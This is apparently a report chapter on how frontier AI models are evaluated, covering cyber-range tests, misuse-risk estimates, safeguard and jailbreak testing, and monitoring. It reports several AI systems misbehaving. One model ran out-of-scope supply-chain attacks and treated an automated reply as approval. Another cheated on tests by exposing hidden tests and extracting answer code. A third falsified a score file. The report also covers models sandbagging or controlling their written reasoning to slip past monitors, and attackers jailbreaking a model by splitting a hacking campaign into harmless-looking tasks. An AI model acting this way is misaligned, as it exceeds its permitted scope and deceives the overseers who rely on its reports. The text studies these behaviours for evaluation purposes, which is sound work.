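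Tests also become too easy as models improve. The later Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest short-suite tasks every time, even with the low token limit, so those tasks couldn't measure how much further its ability went. UK AISI therefore spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

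On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders deliberately left no route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

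The test was easier than UK AISI had intended. An error in the network's configuration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. The network had automated protection but no people watching it, one Windows security feature was off, and it had none of the cloud services that most companies use. The models ran without their usual safeguards. But better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide might have made the attacks more effective, so UK AISI treats the results as a minimum.

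Zero Energy also provides some outside evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra belongs at OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can reach by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. UK AISI gave the models only a goal, and they worked out new techniques and built their own tools. This supports OpenAI's Critical designation, but the models started from an easier position and faced no defenders, so there is some doubt about how hardened the target was.

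### What ten runs can show

The April result for Mythos Preview, three successes in ten attempts (30 per cent), is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 65 per cent. These are the ends of the usual 95 per cent interval, which is wide because ten attempts are too few to establish the rate precisely. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time would get three or more successes in about one in forty sets of ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time would get three or fewer about as often.

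The improvement to six of ten in May is therefore less certain than it looks. If both checkpoints had a true success rate near 45 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement. The December results leave much less doubt, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That puts its true success rate on that range above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

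Failures need even more caution. Let p be the model's true chance of success in one run. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. That rate would be alarming if an attacker could keep trying. Even at a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

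To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs n failures in a row, where 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The smallest such n is 299. Based on GPT-6.2 Astra's typical runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours in total, although many can go on at once. For low rates, the upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n.

Recording the steps a model completes gives more information from each run. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones on average but never finished it, so a record of completed runs alone would not distinguish it from a model that couldn't take the first step. Testers can also do more runs where they are most uncertain. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, the method cut between 57 and 97 per cent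 of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most, so it will probably cut fewer trials when testers are trying to show that a model can't do something.

Repeating a test many times does not show how a model would perform under different conditions. If a model fails to break into a network in 299 attempts, the tester knows that it rarely breaks into that network with those tools. A different network might have a flaw that the model would find at once. A tester who wants to know about company networks in general would learn more from running the model ten times on each of 30 different networks than from running it 300 times on one.

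### What a model does unasked

All of these results concern what a model can do when told to. A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do without being told, and it must be tested differently. A capability test pushes the model as hard as possible, and one genuine success proves the ability. Pushing would spoil the result of a propensity test, so the tester gives the model ordinary work, leaves it an opportunity to overstep its instructions, and counts how often it does so.

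UK AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It gave the model a security-testing job with limited scope, in a simulation that included an imitation of the wider internet. UK AISI looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off, so these aren't the rates to expect from the public product.

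Ambiguity about whether the model had permission to attack may explain part of the 29.2 per cent, but it can't explain all of it. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, though in some of those cases its reasoning included a remark that the reply was probably automated. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

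The percentages also combine willingness with skill, because a model completes an attack only if it tries and then succeeds. A rate of 29 per cent could come from a model that tries in 30 per cent of runs and nearly always succeeds, or from one that nearly always tries and usually fails. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero because it kept to its instructions or because it wasn't good enough to finish. Testers can separate willingness from skill by counting attempts as well as completed attacks, and by instructing the model to carry out the same attack to test its capability.

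This may partly explain an apparent conflict with OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. A model could break its instructions less often across a wide range of tests and still complete more forbidden attacks in this one because it is a better hacker. It could also be less well aligned in this kind of situation, and the overall rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

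The model may also behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation, which UK AISI considers the main limitation of simulation here. The institute also used earlier incidents to design its assessment, which is a sensible way to find known problems but can miss new ones.

Low propensity rates matter more than low capability rates, because ordinary users run these models all the time without meaning any harm. If a model overstepped its instructions in one task out of 10,000 and handled a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 100 times a day. A tester would need about 30,000 runs with no overstepping to rule out a rate that high.

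## Estimating misuse risk

The harm people will do with a model depends on its abilities and safeguards, how many people want to do harm, and how much they could do without it. A model that writes flawless fraudulent emails adds little harm if criminals' old templates already fool as many victims as the criminals can handle. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They add that a developer that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

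### The estimate

A simple estimate of the harm that a model adds in a year is

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success − harm that safeguards prevent.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the uplift, which comes from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Suppose people attempt some crime 1,000 times a year, and 1 per cent of attempts, or 10, succeed without the model. An uplift of 1.4 raises the success rate to 1.4 per cent, or 14 successes, so the model adds 4. If each success does 2 million dollars of damage, the added harm is 8 million dollars a year.

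The trial's interval for the uplift ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean 7.4 successes, about 3 fewer than without the model, and the high end would mean 26.2, about 16 more. So even if the trial's result applied to this crime, it would not show whether the model prevents about 3 crimes, perhaps by misleading the criminals, or adds about 16.

Now suppose that safeguards lead the people behind 90 per cent of the attempts to give up on the model and carry on without it. Those 900 attempts return to the baseline chance of success and produce 9 successes. The other 100 still have a 1.4 per cent chance and produce 1.4 successes. The total is 10.4, so the model adds only 0.4 successes and the safeguards prevent 3.6.

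The example holds the number of attempts at 1,000, which may be its least realistic feature. A model that makes a crime cheaper to commit could attract more people or let each person try more often. If attempts doubled and the chance of success stayed the same, there would be 20 successes instead of 10. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore let attempts, chance of success and harm per success all change when they compare a world with the model to one without it.

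### Which numbers are guesses

| Term | What evaluators can measure | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Common crimes, from surveys of victims and police or insurance records | Rare attacks, and how many more people a model will attract |
| Chance without the model | Results of a trial's control group, and records of past attacks | Anything that almost nobody has tried |
| Chance with the model | Results of trials and simulated attacks | Whether those results carry over to real crimes |
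| Harm per success | Losses from past cases | Losses from an attack without precedent |
| Effect of safeguards | The time that testers need to defeat them | How long real offenders would persist |

Computer crime has some of the best records, but even there, estimates of the damage without AI are rough. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of 500 billion dollars a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Victims reported losses of 16.6 billion dollars to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate.

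From this, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Nearly three quarters of that would come from low-skilled crime such as phishing. They leave out all defensive uses of AI, which they believe are most advanced against this kind of crime. If defenders prevented three quarters of the low-skilled harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

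Even with the lowest figure for worldwide damage, the added harm stays above 1 billion dollars, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. They also had to assume how the damage divides among types of attack and how much the model helps with each, and varying the worldwide total does not test those assumptions.

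Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the terms for one type of attack, discuss their differences and estimate again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success, which can't exceed 100 per cent. The team also asked language models to act as experts. The models' estimates of the chances were close to the human ones, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, so using them in place of the experts' would have hidden much of the doubt.

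Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk from seven of the nine types of attack they studied, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Numerical estimates are still useful for finding where experts disagree, since two experts who both call a risk "high" may have very different numbers of attackers in mind.

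Biological attacks are much harder to estimate because almost no sophisticated ones have occurred in modern times. Anterola and colleagues give no figure for them.

### From one task to a whole project

Trials usually measure how much a model helps with a few tasks, but a serious crime has several stages that must all succeed. Suppose a project has four stages, and the chances of passing each stage, once reached, are 80, 50, 25 and 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent chance of completing the project, which is the baseline in the example above.

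A model that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise the whole project's chance of success only from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Doubling the chance of success at the last stage would double the project's chance. If the model multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.4, up to a limit of 100 per cent, the project's chance would rise to about 3.4 per cent, or 24 extra successes in 1,000 attempts instead of 4. A trial of one task can therefore overstate or understate the effect on a project, depending on which task it is and how much the model helps with the others.

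Anterola and colleagues find this pattern in biology. Models help most with gathering information, and some tests of that ability have become too easy to show further progress. The practical stages still stop most people. This is reassuring only while those stages stay hard, and laboratory automation is making some of them easier.

Attackers are more likely to complete a stage if they have more than one way to do it. Suppose the hospital gang has a 20 per cent chance of getting in by tricking an employee and a 10 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent.

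### Testing the safeguards

Evaluators first run the same tests with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show what the model could contribute, and the difference shows how much the safeguards withhold from someone who does not try to bypass them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that having beginners carry out a large part of a simulated attack can also show whether proposed safeguards would be enough.

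Next, evaluators measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this. Experts write a set of requests that a real offender would need the model to answer. A red team tries to get the answers, and the evaluators record how many requests each tester completes and how many hours that takes. They score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

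Constant account bans would interrupt this work, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The evaluators add that time to the first team's totals. Experts have to estimate the effect of illegal methods, which testers can't use.

The testers then use these hours to estimate the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crime requires 30 answers and that an offender can get 3 a day from an unprotected model, so the work takes 10 days. Defeating the safeguards adds 20 days. If only a tenth of offenders would persist for 30 days, the safeguards keep the other 90 per cent from getting the model's full help. This is one way to arrive at the 90 per cent in the first example. The testers can measure the 20 days fairly well, but they rely on expert judgement for the share of offenders who would persist.

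Evaluators also need to check the monitoring that backs up the filters, because logging suspicious requests doesn't prevent misuse unless someone reviews the logs. Testers can run accounts that behave like an offender's and record how many the monitors flag, how soon those accounts are banned, and how many innocent users the monitors flag.

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a *universal jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes big differences in the effort needed. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and the differences in effort seemed to come mostly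 from how much work the developer had put into its defences.

Seven hours is the time needed to find a jailbreak, but copying one posted online may take minutes. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may become a less useful measure.

Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and the developer to fix any serious weakness within a month. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because the crime itself takes a long time. A month would be far too slow for many cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through even Zero Energy in less than a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

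### What developers see of real misuse

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) places misuse and crime among the AI risks that already cause considerable harm. Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports in which developers describe misuse they have found on their own services.

One of the most detailed accounts of misuse is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number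 of cases.

The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and many of the jobs looked harmless on their own. Claude explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also documented the work for later use. Most of the hacking tools were standard and available to anyone.

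Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

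This is good evidence that a model can raise the number of attacks a small team can run at once. It is much weaker evidence that a model makes each attack more likely to succeed, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same people would have broken into without Claude. The case also shows that a safeguard test made up only of openly criminal requests will miss an attacker who asks for the same help in harmless-looking pieces.

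Threat reports give an incomplete picture of misuse. Anthropic did not name the victims, quantify the damage, or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that outside investigators could use to confirm its account. A developer can report only the misuse it detects, so a rise in reported cases may reflect more misuse or better monitoring. It usually can't see what the same people did with a competitor's model. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and reporting an attack it stopped makes its monitoring look good.

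Attackers might not use a developer's service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. If the models behind those agents ran on the attackers' own machines, no developer could have monitored the attack.

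### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so its developer can't monitor the copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals. In the first example, the safeguards would then prevent almost no misuse, so the model would add about 4 successes a year instead of 0.4 for as long as people found the copies useful. Evaluators should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further for the harmful task.

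Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that remains in copies of a model. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

An estimate of added harm leaves out benefits of open weights, such as letting people use a model without sending private data to its developer. Open-weight models can also be used for defense. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents after safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping.

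Capable open-weight models limit how long the safeguards on closed models remain useful. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven months on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on short tasks, but on the simulated network The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on that network is therefore larger than the headline range suggests. On the other hand, UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability. The American centre,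 then called CAISI, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

The open models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for DeepSeek's lower ability.

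In the first example, safeguards on a closed model prevent 3.6 successes a year. If an open model offers the same help 4 to 7 months later and offenders switch to it, those safeguards will have prevented only about 1.2 to 2.1 successes in total. The delay is more valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

The gap may have narrowed since July. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Neither test covers a whole attack. According to Axios, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were released.

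### Marginal uplift or absolute capability

Developers disagree about whether *marginal uplift* or *absolute capability* should trigger stronger safeguards. Marginal uplift is how much a model adds to what people can already do, and absolute capability is what the model can do regardless of what else is available. Google DeepMind bases its cyberattack threshold on uplift, measured as the extra harm compared with having no generative AI, whereas OpenAI bases its threshold on absolute capability. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

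The case for marginal uplift is that a model should be judged by the harm it adds. Withholding a model from the public prevents little harm if criminals can download an equally helpful one, and it deprives defenders and everyone else of the benefits.

But the estimate depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model raises the chance of a successful attack by more than 20 per cent over existing tools. Ten successive models that each raised it by 10 per cent over the previous one would all fall below that threshold, though together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6. A company that released a poorly protected model would also raise the baseline, giving its competitors a reason to protect theirs less.

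A fixed baseline solves this problem. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's comparison with no generative AI has a similar effect. But an old baseline becomes harder to test against and gives a developer less information about what today's release would add. Thresholds based on uplift can also be worded too vaguely to determine whether a model has crossed them. Anterola and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave the "significant help" with novel weapons described in its threshold, if the threshold was read literally.

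Absolute thresholds are easier for outsiders to check and harder for a company to dispute, but they can require burdensome safeguards on a model that adds nothing to what is already available.

Anterola and colleagues built their estimate around added harm, but the first trigger they propose for cyberattacks is absolute. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete The Last Ones at all with 100 million tokens per attempt. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't activate the trigger. However, with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring two or three successes would do what they intended.

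An absolute threshold seems a better trigger for safeguards than an estimate of added harm, because such estimates still involve too many guesses to base a release decision on. They are more useful for later decisions, such as whether restricting a closed model still prevents much harm once an equally capable open model is available.

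## Judging whether a test result can be believed

A fixed threshold helps only if the score a developer compares with it is right. Scores can be wrong because the testers ran the test badly, because the model had already seen the answers, or because the model did not honestly try its best.

| Problem | How it biases the result | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low | The score rises with better tools, better prompts or more computing time |
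| Leaked test items | Ability looks too high | The model does much better on published tasks than on new ones |
| Cheating | Ability looks too high if cheats count as successes, and may look too low if they count as failures | The logs show the model copying answers or attacking the scoring program |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability looks too low | The model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind, or improves suddenly after a little extra training |
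| Evaluation awareness | Either way, though behaviour often looks too good | The model mentions tests in its reasoning, or acts differently in a more realistic setting |

Weak elicitation and leaked test items are the easiest problems to deal with. Testers can put more resources into elicitation, and they can replace leaked items with new tasks. OpenAI wrote new tasks when it suspected that Astra had seen the answers to a public hacking test. But weak elicitation lowers scores and leaked items raise them, so a score affected by both may still look plausible.

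Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to detect. A model might do it if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluators can't easily tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, even monitors designed to spot sandbagging missed it. This shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it does so without instructions.

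### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates the time horizon by running a model on software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too much for this to work. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffolding.

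| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. Without cheating, it solves two and fails three, and it cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if the testers exclude those five tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50 per cent, so it would probably be longer than 40 hours if cheating counts as success and shorter otherwise.

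None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom.

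The choice also changes how worrying the model looks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and its task suite can't reliably measure a horizon as long as 270 hours.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, because the scores came from the developer and an estimate based on a trend would miss a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to block any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports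 that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

To get a better measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes a task's wording affects how often a model cheats.

### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a capability test, it could lead the model to sandbag or cheat. In a test of what the model does unasked, the model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it believes nothing real is at stake.

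UK AISI faced this problem when GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real networks. But UK AISI notes in OpenAI's system card that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could therefore still attack a real system by mistake.

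In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Measurements from 2026 are often higher. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent of samples. When OpenAI had models redo programming tasks from its own staff, the rates were 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

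These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. In both direct comparisons, though, the newer model showed more awareness. Apollo, which had only three days with Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model mentioned testing so often.

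In its programming tasks, OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the tasks, and about 57 per cent fewer after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness. Awareness that shows in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that doesn't show there still could.

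Models can recognise tests more often than they mention them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

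That measures what models can do when asked, and they may never do it unprompted while working. Some of the score may also reflect writing style. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores for real conversations. Li and colleagues partly correct for this.

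### Three things to explain

A regulator who asks a developer to explain a test result may want to know why the model acted as it did, why the evaluator drew its conclusion, or why the developer decided to proceed. Only the first question requires examining the model's internal workings.

Readers can easily follow METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing how the model works internally, because METR published its scoring rule, the scores other rules would have given, and the evidence it used instead of the scores. To judge a developer's decision, the regulator needs to know who made it, what they knew and what risk they accepted. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had become harder to monitor, and said it did so because the model did better than its predecessor in alignment tests. A reader can disagree with that decision without knowing how Astra works internally.

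To explain the model's own actions, investigators have two main sources of evidence: its written reasoning and its internal activity.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, usually with the help of another model. *Monitorability* is how well these checks detect misbehaviour.

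OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, but its system card also describes a fall in ordinary tests, mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. In a few of these ordinary tests, a planted hint changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the hint.

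OpenAI measured models' control over their reasoning by giving them instructions about how to write it, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Once, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then it gave the correct answer.

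One reason to keep relying on written reasoning is that, in OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide the working for a hard problem inside unrelated text, so a plan that requires written working should be harder to conceal. Regulators can also read written reasoning without special training because it is in ordinary language.

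METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training could have taught it to hide its intentions, and had shared internal incidents with METR. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to evade detection.

The argument against relying on models' reasoning as evidence is that it may not stay useful. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this evidence valuable but "fragile". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year developers will very probably no longer be able to use it as they do now. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend a design that OpenAI used in Astra, until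 models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the critics, wants an industry standard for monitorability.

Falling monitorability also weakens part of OpenAI's reason for releasing Astra. In the programming tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and it flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,218 tasks. If Astra's reasoning shows less of its misbehaviour, some of that drop may come from missed cases. Tests based on the models' actions avoid this problem. In a hacking test with a planted, forbidden target, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Astra therefore probably does behave better, but the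 size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Internal activity

A model can also process information without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read some of this activity in Anthropic's Claude models. A model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers. For each layer, they calculate

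J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where h_layer is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last one. J records how a small change midway would, on average, change what the model is about to write or might write later. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one particular conversation. Applying J to the activity at some moment, followed by the model's own final step, gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to use.

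Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of how Claude reached its answer.

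Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to study evaluation awareness. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared among its internal words before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for those and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

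That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so at least some of the good behaviour depended on the suppressed patterns. In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, and it usually gave ethical reasons. The runs used only six versions of one scenario. The suppressed words included general ones such as "experiment" and "testing", so the change may have affected more than the model's belief that it was in a test.

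The method can also reveal deception as it happens. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As the model typed the false numbers, the method detected words inside it that included "manipulation."

Internal activity may be harder for a model to disguise than text, and researchers can change it and see what happens. But the method gives an incomplete picture. It can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate. For example, "fake" could refer to the emails, the whole scenario or something the model plans to fake. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and well-practised misbehaviour might not appear at all. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders can't check the results on Claude without access to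 its internals.

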